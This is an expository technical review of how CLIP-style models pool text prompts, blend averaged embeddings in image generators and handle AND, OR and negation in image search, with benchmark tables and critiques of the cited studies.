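| Dataset | Class names only | CHiLS, real kinds | CHiLS, kinds from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 53.1 | 85.3 | 53.5 |
| Fruits-360 | 58.8 | 59.2 | 60.1 |
| CIFAR20 | 59.6 | 85.3 | 65.0 |
| Entity30 | 70.3 | 88.9 | 71.7 |
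| Entity13 | 77.5 | 92.6 | 78.1 |
| Nonliving26 | 79.8 | 90.7 | 81.7 |
| Living17 | 91.1 | 93.8 | 91.6 |

The real kinds usually helped a great deal, while GPT-3's lists helped much less. So most of the improvement came from knowing exactly what the dataset contains, which can't be learned from the class names alone. In another experiment, Novack and colleagues grouped the thousand ImageNet categories at different levels of the hierarchy. At the top level, CHiLS raised accuracy from 67 to 97 percent. At the sixth level, where 96 percent of the classes had no further kinds, it raised accuracy only from 63 to 65 percent.

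These comparisons test several texts per class against the class name alone. They show that naming the kinds helps, but not that taking the maximum over the kinds works better than averaging them.

### Mean, maximum or the top few

Moayeri and colleagues tested different ways of pooling the scores of many texts into one score for the class. They first observed that CLIP does badly on atypical members of a class. It recognised 97.3 percent of typical pears, but only 45.2 percent of peeled pears and 30.3 percent of puréed ones. It recognised 84.5 percent of typical foxes, but only 52.0 percent of Arctic foxes, which look more like wolves. In ImageNet, classes with more varied images tended to have lower accuracy, although the correlation was modest for CLIP (−0.28).

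CLIP often recognised such images when the text named what was unusual about them. For instance, Moayeri and colleagues measured how well a text's score separated pictures of molten cake from pictures of other things. Adding "molten" to "cake" improved average precision by more than 40 points. The image embeddings therefore contained enough information to find the molten cakes, but the vector for "cake" was poorly aligned with them.

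To cover this variety, they asked a language model, Vicuna, for the kinds of each object, the states it can be in, its visual features, the things that appear near it, and its typical backgrounds. They added general attributes such as size, age and the region where someone took the picture. This produced hundreds of texts per class. The score of a class was the average of the $k$ best matches among its texts:

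$$s_{\text{class}}(I)=\frac1k\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }k}v\cdot t_j$$

This is the maximum when $k=1$ and the plain mean when $k$ equals the number of texts. Moayeri and colleagues used $k=16$. A picture of pear purée can then match the texts about purée, juice and smoothies without a poor match to "whole pear" lowering its score.

They compared their method with CLIP's usual single vector, with CHiLS, and with two methods that average. DCLIP averages the scores of visual descriptions written by a language model, and WaffleCLIP averages the scores of texts with random words added. The eight datasets recorded subgroups within each class, such as the kind or state of an object, or the income level of the household in the photograph. Averaged over these datasets and over two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, the accuracies in percent were:

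| Method | Pooling | All images | Worst 20% of classes | Worst 20% of subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | one vector | 73.2 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| DCLIP | mean | 72.7 | 45.4 | 32.7 |
| WaffleCLIP | mean | 73.4 | 45.0 | 33.3 |
| CHiLS | maximum | 74.1 | 46.0 | 34.8 |
| Many attributes | mean of the top 16 | 74.8 | 47.5 | 35.8 |

The two averaging methods did about as well as the class name alone. Top-16 pooling gained 1.5 points overall and 2.7 points on the worst-served subgroups. Moayeri and colleagues illustrate the gain with a striking case, King Penguins in the class "bird", where CLIP's accuracy rose from 46 to 74 percent. On DollarStreet, a set of household photographs from around the world, accuracy for the worst-served income group rose from 34.8 to 37.2 percent. With BLIP-2, it rose only from 31.9 to 32.8 percent, slightly below WaffleCLIP's 33.1.

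Average accuracy also rose across nine datasets with narrower classes and no recorded subgroups, such as ImageNet and a collection of flower photographs. CLIP's rose from 60.7 to 62.6 percent, and BLIP-2's from 53.3 to 53.9 percent.

The methods in the table differ in both their texts and their pooling, so a better test keeps the texts fixed. Moayeri and colleagues varied $k$ from 1 to 128 and also mixed the top-$k$ score with the plain mean. Moving away from the mean at first improved accuracy both overall and on the worst 5 percent of classes, with much larger gains for those classes. Moving closer to the maximum continued to help the worst classes but began to lower overall accuracy. With $k=1$, a single misleading text in the wrong class can decide the answer. The best overall rule was therefore between the mean and the maximum.

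In another test, they added the types of attribute one at a time. Top-16 pooling kept improving, averaging levelled off, and CHiLS got worse. They attribute the decline to the softmax in CHiLS, which they argue requires an image to match one kind and be unlike the others. That works for separate kinds such as corgi and poodle, but not for overlapping descriptions such as "sliced" and "on a table". But the softmax divides every candidate's score by the same number, so in exact arithmetic it can't change which class scores highest. CHiLS more likely got worse because it relies on the single best match, and adding texts increases the chance that this match is misleading.

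Rounding errors may also contribute. With CLIP on ImageNet, CHiLS got 0.11 percent of the images right, about the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that multiplying probabilities over 1,000 classes and about 11,000 texts gives numbers so small that rounding errors determine the result. Adding the scores instead gives the same ranking in theory and avoids the tiny numbers. Moayeri and colleagues report that a version without the softmax, which takes the highest score among the kinds, did not fail this way.

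### Averaging the vectors or the scores

It also matters whether a classifier averages the vectors or the scores. DCLIP and WaffleCLIP average scores. CLIP's prompt ensembling averages the vectors and then uses the cosine, which divides the average score by the length of the average vector $\bar t$:

$$\cos(v,\bar t)=\frac{1}{\|\bar t\|}\cdot\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}v\cdot t_j$$

As with normalised sums, dividing each average by its length raises the scores of classes with varied texts more, which can correct the classification of the goldfish image. If "dog" and "goldfish" have a cosine of 0.7, their average has a length of 0.92. If "orange" and "apple" have a cosine of 0.9, their average has a length of 0.97. After the division, the image scores 0.239 for "pet" and 0.231 for the class that averages "orange" and "apple".

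The same boost applies to every image, including pictures of oranges, so it can also cause errors. Moayeri and colleagues found that averaging vectors instead of scores improved accuracy on the worst classes but lowered overall accuracy in most settings.

### Pictures with both things

Image generators can show what an averaged embedding represents. If the average of "lion" and "cat" represents both concepts, the pictures should show a lion next to a cat. If it represents a blend, they should show one animal that is half lion and half cat. If it represents either concept, some pictures should show a lion and others a cat.

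Averaging the embeddings of two scene photographs has often produced a scene with both things. Zbinden (2022), in *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, built a small generator modelled on OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from CLIP image embeddings. He averaged the embeddings of a mountain photograph and a beach photograph, and the generator drew a beach with a mountain. When he averaged the text embeddings of two captions and converted the result into an image embedding, the generator drew what both captions described, as if he had joined them into one sentence.

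In *SMIC*, a study of image compression, Bachard and Maugey (2024) added the CLIP vector of a photograph of people to that of a landscape, using the weighted sum $v_1+\alpha v_2$. As they increased $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 2, people became more prominent in the generated pictures, and at high weights parts of the landscape disappeared. They claim to prove that adding CLIP vectors adds meanings, but their evidence consists of selected pictures. They also report failures, which they attribute to concepts that never appeared together in CLIP's training data.

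That explanation fits the superposition account, because a generator trained on pictures of two things together would learn to draw both when given the sum of their embeddings. Without such pictures, it has to generate an image unlike those it was trained on. Zbinden's results are also single examples, so neither work shows how often averaging two embeddings produces a scene with both things.

### How often both concepts appear

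Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, counted. They mixed the text embeddings of 1,000 random pairs of nouns in different proportions, and generated ten pictures per pair with Stable Diffusion. A concept counted as present if the picture's CLIP score with its name was above 0.15. For the 116 pairs mixed half and half, the results were:

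| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| At least two pictures each contained both concepts | 72 |
| Both concepts appeared in at least two pictures each, but at most one picture had both | 28 |
| At least one concept appeared in fewer than two pictures | 16 |

The 28 pairs in the middle row look like an OR, since the generator drew one concept in some pictures and the other concept in others. The 72 pairs in the top row include scenes, such as a calf in a cave for "calf" and "cave", and hybrids, such as an armoured spider for "armour" and "spider". Matsuhira and colleagues suggest that scenes are more likely when people often photograph the two things together, and hybrids when one of the words can work as an adjective. They did not count scenes and hybrids separately.

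Two pictures out of ten is also a low threshold, and the detector may be too easily triggered. When one concept had a tenth of the weight, the detector still found it in at least two pictures for 15 to 27 percent of the pairs. A picture that vaguely resembles both concepts might pass. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about search, because Stable Diffusion does not use the text embeddings from CLIP's shared space.

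### Pictures of one hybrid thing

Olearo, Longari and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared averaged text embeddings with three methods that keep the embeddings separate. They used the same generator, which starts from noise and removes it in steps. One of the three methods switches from the first prompt to the second partway through the steps, another alternates between the prompts, and the last gives each prompt to a different part of the network. A hundred young adults ranked the four results for 22 pairs by how well they showed a coherent hybrid.

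Averaging came last overall. In comparisons with averaging, participants preferred alternating prompts 60 percent of the time, switching 61 percent, and splitting the network 55 percent. For combinations of a portrait and a famous painting, they preferred alternating 82 percent of the time.

The exception was pairs of similar things, such as lion and cat or avocado and pineapple. For these, participants preferred averaging to alternating in 57 percent of comparisons and to splitting the network in 70 percent, while averaging and switching did equally well. This fits the idea that an average of two similar concepts still lies close to both. But the category had only five pairs, and rabbit and lion strongly influenced the result because more than half the participants ranked averaging first for that pair. Olearo and colleagues chose the most appealing of ten pictures for each method and pair,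 so the study compares the methods at their best and doesn't show how often averaging produces a hybrid.

Averaging only part of the embedding can produce hybrids more reliably. *Zero-Shot Visual Concept Blending Without Text Guidance* (Makino, Yamaguchi and Sakai, 2025) describes a method that starts with one source image and two reference images. It compares the references number by number in a transformed CLIP embedding. Where their numbers are similar, it replaces the source's number with their average, and elsewhere it keeps the source's number. A car combined with two pictures of squirrels became a smaller, rounder car.

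In a test with 100 participants, each person saw a generated picture and guessed which of four pairs of references had influenced it. For 11 of the 12 pairs, participants chose the correct pair more often than they chose it for a picture generated from the source alone. When the rule for "similar" was too loose, the references had too much influence, and a car combined with two castles became a castle. A plain average mixes every number in the embedding equally, so it can't keep a car's shape while taking only a squirrel's look.

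## Search tests with two concepts, and rules applied outside the embedding

Alshehri and colleagues tested two-concept searches on photographs from COCO. For each pair of objects, they checked which group of photographs (both objects, only A, only B, or neither) got the highest average score from ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP.

They encoded each query as a whole sentence, such as "a cat and a dog", and did not search with summed vectors. Their results therefore apply to sums only to the extent that the embedding of each sentence resembles the sum of the embeddings of its two concepts.

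### Which images score highest

For AND queries, images with both objects had the highest average score in only 60 percent of the object pairs. In the rest, images with just one of the objects scored higher on average. OR queries caused fewer problems, since evidence of either object raises the score and either object satisfies the query. For "neither A nor B" queries, images with both objects scored highest, and images with neither did not come first for any pair.

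CLIP recognises the individual objects fairly well. When the query was just an object's name, CLIP scored an image with the object above an image without it 88 percent of the time. But it ranked the images for "no X" almost exactly as it did for "X", with a correlation of 0.94.

Replacing "and" with "or" made just as little difference. The two rankings correlated at about 0.94, nearly as high as the 0.95 for two wordings of the same query. Replacing one of the objects changed the ranking much more. CLIP therefore produces nearly the same ranking for AND and OR searches, and that ranking fits each of them to some degree. In roughly 73 to 86 percent of comparisons, an image that satisfied an AND or OR query scored higher than one that didn't.

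Such percentages can be high even when the top results are poor. For "car and cow", a correct image outscored an incorrect one 92 percent of the time, yet five of the top ten images lacked a car, a cow or both. In a collection of 5,000 photographs, an image that outscores 92 percent of the wrong ones still ranks below about 400 of them. For "stop sign and bus" and for "carrot and orange", all of the top ten images were wrong, while for "cat and dog" all ten were right. Part of this difference may reflect how rare each pair is, because if fewer than ten images in the collection show both objects, some of the top ten must be wrong.

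### How close a sentence comes to a sum

Alshehri and colleagues compared the sentence scores with simple combinations of the two single-object scores. The score for "A and B" had a correlation of 0.82 with the average of the two scores and 0.74 with the minimum, which represents a strict AND. The average ranks images exactly as a summed query does, so a written AND behaves more like a summed query than a strict AND.

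The sentence and the sum are not interchangeable, however. If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.82 means that the two queries rank about one in five pairs of images in opposite orders. A summed query might put the images with both objects first for more or fewer than 60 percent of the object pairs.

A second test looked at the text embeddings themselves. Alshehri and colleagues split the embedding $t$ of a sentence about A and B into a combination of the single embeddings $a$ and $b$ and a remainder $r$ that is perpendicular to both:

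$$t=\alpha\,a+\omega\,b+r,\qquad v\cdot t=\alpha\,s_A+\omega\,s_B+v\cdot r$$

The first two terms are a weighted-sum query, so anything that makes the sentence behave like a minimum, a maximum or a negation must come from $r$. Across 3,081 pairs of objects, the share $\alpha/(\alpha+\omega)$ was typically 0.52 for "and", 0.53 for "or" and 0.51 for "neither ... nor", but 0.59 for "A but not B".

These weights are equal whenever the sentence is equally similar to both single texts, however large the remainder $r$ is, so their balance is not enough to support the researchers' interpretation that the text encoder averages the concepts. The share of the variation in scores that comes from $r$ is more relevant, and the researchers describe it as low.

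The remainder $r$ does contain some useful information. Ranking images by $v\cdot r$ alone put correct images above incorrect ones 68 to 85 percent of the time for AND, OR and simple negation. For "neither ... nor" the figure was 17 percent, so the remainder usually ranked the wrong images higher. Giving $r$ more weight raised the negation score from 12 to about 66 percent but helped AND and OR only slightly. A plain sum has no such remainder, so it probably does a little worse at AND than the written sentence, though this was not measured.

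### Choosing between captions

The same team built a benchmark, FACTOR-Bench, that shows a model one image and two captions. Its main part has 1,100 questions. For a photograph with a car and no bicycle, the model should rank "car and bicycle" below both "car" and "car or bicycle". Images were included only if an object detector confirmed their COCO annotations. Random guessing gets 50 percent right.

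| Model | AND | OR | Not A | Neither | A but not B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 68.7 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 54.4 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | 76.7 | 74.0 | 59.7 | 55.2 | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| NegCLIP | 96.0 | 53.3 | 66.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| NegationCLIP | 91.3 | 62.7 | 76.3 | 58.8 | 79.2 | 73.2 |

NegCLIP and NegationCLIP are versions of CLIP trained further on captions with deliberate errors or negations. Both do very well on the AND questions. But the images in those questions show exactly one of the two objects, so a model could do well by always scoring the caption that names fewer objects higher. And because the benchmark tests classification, it doesn't measure whether a search for "car and bicycle" would put the right images first.

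In *Logic Unseen*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) introduced LogicBench, which uses more natural language. They collected captions containing words such as "and" or "or" from existing datasets and had several language models write three wrong versions of each. The models they tested, including CLIP and several fine-tuned variants, chose the right caption on average 49 percent of the time for conjunction and 46 percent for disjunction, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On image questions of all kinds, humans scored 96 percent and the large version of CLIP scored 37 percent.

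One of their examples shows a man holding a spatula and a pan. CLIP scored the caption with "a spatula and a pan" at 0.290 and the one with "a spatula or a pan" at 0.294. They count the second as a logical error, although under inclusive OR it is true of the picture, just less informative.

Models may also be able to answer many of the questions from the wording of the captions alone. When Zhou and colleagues trained CLIP only on multiple-choice questions of this type, it got 91 percent of the image questions right, but in an ordinary COCO search it put the right image first only 0.16 percent of the time. A version trained only to recognise the type of logic in a caption, without using images, got 71 percent. LogicBench scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model checks "and" or "or" against a picture.

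### Merged vectors on the same images

Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering*, come closer to testing sums. They used 1,000 artificial scenes from CLEVR-HOPE, each with at least two objects that differ in shape, colour, material and size. Each query described the objects in a scene, such as "a large red rubber sphere and a small blue metallic cube". They measured Recall@10, the share of queries with a matching image among the top ten results.

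They compared a joint prompt, an average of one text vector per object, and separate scores for the objects:

| Method | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 0.230 |
| Average of the object vectors | 0.046 to 0.094 |
| Separate scores, minimum | 0.089 |
| Separate scores, soft minimum | 0.092 |

Searching with the average found the right scene less than half as often as searching with the sentence. Before averaging the object vectors, Prakash and colleagues had steered them, shifting them towards the desired attributes and away from contrasting ones, and 0.094 is the best result over several steering strengths. Steering may itself have hurt the results, since correcting only the objects whose attributes CLIP had confused also lowered Recall@10, to 0.144. On real photographs from the Visual Genome dataset, averaging caused a smaller drop, from 0.259 to 0.208.

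They conclude that merging several objects into one query vector destroys the information needed to find the scene. Their test of separate scores doesn't fit this explanation well. It kept one query vector per object and ranked images by their lowest score, so it merged nothing on the query side, yet it did no better than averaging. For this test, CLIP first fetched 100 candidates using the whole sentence, and these included the right scene for 67 percent of the queries. Ranking by the lowest score pushed most of the right scenes out of the top ten.

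Both methods still compare the query with a single vector for the whole image, so dilution and poor binding affect both. Steering also affected both.

Prakash and colleagues did much better when they matched the objects in the query with those in each candidate image. This raised Recall@10 to 0.52 in one part of the paper and 0.68 in another. But they took the candidates' objects from the scene annotations and encoded them as text. An ordinary photo collection has no such annotations, so a search engine would first have to detect the objects.

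### A proof that asks for perfect similarity

Brody (2023) argues in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* that cosine similarity itself is the problem. His proof covers any model that embeds images and texts in one space and compares them by cosine. It requires an image to have a similarity of exactly 1 with every true description of it, including those built with "and" and "or", and exactly −1 with every false basic description, such as "a dog" when the image shows no dog.

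If texts can contain "or", they cannot all have a similarity of 1 with the pictures they describe and −1 with all others. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, so a picture of a dog must share its direction with both "a dog" and "a dog or an umbrella". The second text is also true of a picture of an umbrella, so that picture and the text "an umbrella" must point the same way too. The same argument puts all pictures, and all texts that describe any of them, on one ray. However, "an umbrella" is false of the dog picture, so their similarity should be −1, but sharing a direction makes it 1.

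Most of the problem comes from requiring a score of exactly 1. Even without any logical words, a single picture of a dog and an umbrella would have to match both "a dog" and "an umbrella" perfectly, so the two texts would have the same embedding. CLIP scores for correct captions are usually below 0.4, so CLIP fails this requirement even for a simple caption like "a photo of a dog".

Brody leaves open what happens if the requirement holds only approximately. Suppose true descriptions must score at least $c$ and false basic ones at most $-c$, and let $\theta=\arccos c$. Then the angles between "an umbrella" and the umbrella picture, between that picture and the OR text, and between the OR text and the dog picture are each at most $\theta$, so the angle between "an umbrella" and the dog picture is at most $3\theta$. But "an umbrella" is a false description of the dog picture, so that angle must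 also be at least $180^\circ-\theta$. Both bounds cannot hold when $\theta$ is below 45 degrees, so the contradiction remains for any $c$ above about 0.71.

A search only needs a query to score higher with the images that satisfy it than with those that don't, and this weaker requirement avoids the contradiction. Suppose there are only four kinds of picture (dog only, umbrella only, both, neither) and their embeddings are perpendicular to one another. If a text is true of $k$ of these kinds, its embedding can be the sum of their $k$ vectors, scaled to length 1. The text then scores $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is at least 0.5, with each kind it describes, and 0 with the others. A cut-off of 0.4 gives the right answer for AND, OR, "neither ... nor" and every other combination that fits at least one kind of picture.

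This arrangement also meets the weaker standard Brody begins with, where a description counts as true if it outscores its negation. His proof therefore doesn't support his broad conclusion that accurate recognition of basic categories can never extend to arbitrary logical combinations. However, ten concepts give 1,024 kinds of picture, too many for CLIP's embeddings, which have only several hundred dimensions. The arrangement also places a picture of both objects at right angles to the pictures of each one, whereas real CLIP embeddings are largely additive.

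### Scoring the concepts separately

Brody's practical suggestion is to let CLIP recognise the single categories and to combine the results outside the model with something like fuzzy logic. Alshehri and colleagues built a system of this kind. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, first splits the query into concepts, marks which of them should be absent, and identifies the operator. CLIP then scores each concept separately, and a sigmoid turns each score $s_i$ into a number between 0 and 1:

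$$p_i=\sigma\big(\beta(s_i-\mu)\big)$$

For CLIP, $\mu$ is 0.22 and $\beta$ is 30. If the concept should be absent, the system uses $1-p_i$ instead. It combines the $m$ results with a power mean:

$$p_{\text{logic}}=\Big(\frac1m\sum_i p_i^{\gamma}\Big)^{1/\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=1$ this is the ordinary average. Lower values of $\gamma$ bring it closer to the minimum and higher values closer to the maximum. The system uses $\gamma=-1$, the harmonic mean, for AND and $\gamma=10$ for OR.

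It doesn't rank images by this number alone. It keeps the similarity score of the whole sentence, which also reflects the setting and style of the picture, and adds a correction:

$$s_{\text{new}}=s_{\text{sentence}}+\frac1\beta\big(\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{logic}})-\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{mean}})\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{mean}}$ is the arithmetic mean of the $p_i$, and the logit is the inverse of the sigmoid. The correction replaces the averaging that CLIP seems to do with the rule for the operator. If a query has no operator and no negation, the correction is zero.

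The four photographs from the earlier example show the effect. Assume that the sentence "an umbrella and a dog" scores the average of the two single scores:

| Photograph | Sentence | Average of the $p_i$ | Harmonic mean | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.235 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.235 |
| Umbrella only | 0.240 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.188 |
| Dog only | 0.205 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.154 |
| Neither | 0.120 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.120 |

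The combined score of the street scene with both objects hardly changes, because its scores for the two concepts are similar. The umbrella close-up loses 0.052 because it has no dog, and it drops from first to second place.

On FACTOR-Bench, the method raised CLIP's overall accuracy from 58.3 to 85.5 percent. Accuracy rose from 68.7 to 84.7 percent on AND and from 42.0 to 90.7 percent on OR. With SigLIP 2, overall accuracy was 90.7 percent. NegCLIP was already at 96 percent on AND and hardly improved there, but its accuracy on OR rose from 53.3 to 96.0 percent.

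### Strict rules, soft rules and actual searches

Alshehri and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the concept scores in CLIP. They tested these methods on FACTOR-Bench and on NegBench, a benchmark by other researchers. NegBench's captions are longer and more natural, and many contain negations. It includes a four-way choice between captions and a search task, which is scored by how often the right image is in the top five results.

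| Rule for AND and OR | FACTOR-Bench | NegBench, choice | NegBench, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 58.3 | 39.3 | 48.0 |
| Minimum and maximum | 87.5 | 56.1 | 48.5 |
| Products of probabilities | 86.8 | 47.8 | 51.2 |
| Power mean, $\gamma=-1$ for AND | 85.5 | 60.3 | 50.8 |
| Power mean, $\gamma=0.5$ for AND | 83.4 | 61.7 | 51.6 |

The strictest rule did best on the short template captions and worst on the searches, where it barely improved on CLIP. The rule closest to a plain average did best on both NegBench tasks. Salton and Voorhees found something similar in text search, where a soft AND beat a strict one. A soft rule is less affected when CLIP scores an object that is present too low or the language model splits a natural sentence badly.

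The gains in search were also much smaller than the gains in choosing captions. With the default rule, CLIP gained 2.8 points on the NegBench searches, and SigLIP 2 gained 3.0. Ranking by the combined concept scores alone, without the whole sentence, reduced CLIP's result from 50.8 to 34.5, well below plain CLIP, evidently because separate scores leave out much of what a long caption describes.

On ordinary COCO searches, the method left CLIP's results practically unchanged, at 55.2 percent instead of 55.3. This is unsurprising, because the correction is zero for the 97.5 percent of captions that contain no logical operator or negation.

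Keeping the sentence score also makes the result depend on word order. "A and B" and "B and A" have slightly different embeddings, and the correction is the same for both, so it doesn't remove the difference. CLIP gave noticeably different scores to 90 percent of the logically equivalent pairs in FACTOR-Bench, with or without the correction. Rules that use only the separate scores avoid such inconsistencies by construction.

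### Where to put the cut-off

To get a set of matching images rather than a ranking, a user can apply a cut-off to each concept and keep the images that pass all of them. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) call this "concept logic" in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*. They used image encoders other than CLIP's, such as a ResNet-50, and trained a linear map from each into CLIP's space so that CLIP's text embeddings would work with them.

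For each concept that should be present, the filter keeps the images that score at least $k$ standard deviations above the mean for that concept. For each concept that should be absent, it keeps the images that score at least $k$ standard deviations below the mean. It then returns the images that meet every condition. A search for a dog on the beach at sunset required scores at least 2.25 standard deviations above the mean for "a dog" and 2 above it for both "the beach" and "the sunset". A search for skis without snow or people required at least 4 above the mean for "skis", 2 below it for "snow" and 1 below it for "human".

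Measuring scores in standard deviations puts all the concepts on the same scale, but the right $k$ depends on how common each concept is. Suppose a share $q$ of the images shows a dog, and all of these have one score while all the others have a lower one. The dog pictures then lie this many standard deviations above the mean:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

If 1 percent of the images show a dog, the dog images score almost 10 standard deviations above the mean. At 20 percent they score exactly 2 above it, and at 50 percent only 1. A cut-off of 2 would reject every dog image in an album where half the images show one. Real scores vary within each group, so some dog images would pass, but many would not.

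Applying several cut-offs together can also leave very few images. If the three scores in the beach search were independent and normally distributed, only about 6 images in a million would pass. More pass when the concepts are related, as "beach" and "sunset" are. Moayeri and colleagues set the cut-offs separately for each query and show the returned images, which look right. They give no accuracy figures for these searches, so it is unclear how many correct images the filter missed or how well the same cut-offs would work for other queries.

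The factored method instead uses a fixed midpoint $\mu$ for all concepts. Alshehri and colleagues chose $\mu$ and $\beta$ by trying many combinations on COCO images outside the test set, and report that about 50 labelled images are enough for CLIP. The values don't carry over between models, since SigLIP 2 has much lower similarity scores and needs a midpoint of 0.05 instead of 0.22.

The midpoint matters most for negation. Lowering it from 0.22 to 0.18 reduced accuracy on "not A" from 88 to 58 percent, but accuracy on AND only from 84.7 to 76.0 percent. The slope $\beta$ matters more for AND. If $\beta$ is too small, all the $p_i$ are close to 0.5, so their harmonic mean is almost the same as their ordinary average and the correction nearly vanishes. With $\beta=10$, accuracy on AND fell to 75.3 percent.

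They also note that 0.22 is close to the median score of concepts that are present. If so, a hard cut-off there would reject about half of the images that show an umbrella, and a search for two independent concepts would lose about three quarters of the correct images. The sigmoid avoids this because an image just below the midpoint scores only slightly lower than one just above it.

### The cost of separate scores

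A summed query needs two text embeddings and one dot product per image. For a query with two concepts, the factored method needs three text embeddings and three dot products per image, one for the sentence and one for each concept. Alshehri and colleagues searched 500,000 images on a graphics card in 3.05 milliseconds with ordinary CLIP and 3.18 milliseconds with the factored method, about 4 percent longer. This timing assumes that the program already has the concept embeddings and computes all the scores in one operation. Scoring each concept in a separate pass took up to 1.4 times as long as an ordinary search. The timing also excludes the language model that splits up the query, which adds a delay once per query unless the user enters the concepts separately.

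These tests scored every image in the collection. Very large search engines often use an index that finds the vectors closest to a query without comparing them all. A summed query is a single vector, so it works with such an index directly. To rank images by the minimum of two scores, the engine has to fetch candidates first and then apply the rule to them. Any correct image missed in the first step is lost, which happened for a third of the queries when Prakash and colleagues fetched 100 candidates.

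### When a single score is wrong

Combining scores outside the embedding can't correct a wrong score for a single concept. Alshehri and colleagues grouped the FACTOR-Bench questions by how well CLIP detects the harder concept in each. They measured detection by how often an image with the concept outscores one without it.

| Detection of the harder concept | CLIP alone | With separate scores |
|---|---|---|
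| Above 90% | 57.8 | 90.4 |
| 75 to 90% | 61.4 | 85.2 |
| Below 75% | 52.0 | 76.0 |

The method helped in all three groups, but about a quarter of the answers were still wrong when detection was poor. Detection may also be harder in an ordinary collection than in the benchmark, where another model had to confirm the objects in each image. Attributes can be harder to detect than objects. When Moayeri and colleagues tested 28 attributes with a ResNet-50 mapped into CLIP's space, an image with the attribute scored higher than one without it about 80 percent of the time, and colours were among the least reliable attributes.

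Even good detectors can produce mostly wrong results when few images match the query. Suppose a collection of 10,000 photographs includes 20 with an umbrella and a dog, 400 with only an umbrella, 400 with only a dog, and 9,180 with neither. Each filter passes 90 percent of the images that show its object and 5 percent of those that don't, and the errors are independent. About 75 images pass both filters, of which 16 show both objects, 36 show one, and 23 show neither. Stricter cut-offs that pass 70 percent of the images with the object and 1 percent of those without it would return about 16 images, 10 of them correct, but would miss half of the photographs that show both objects.
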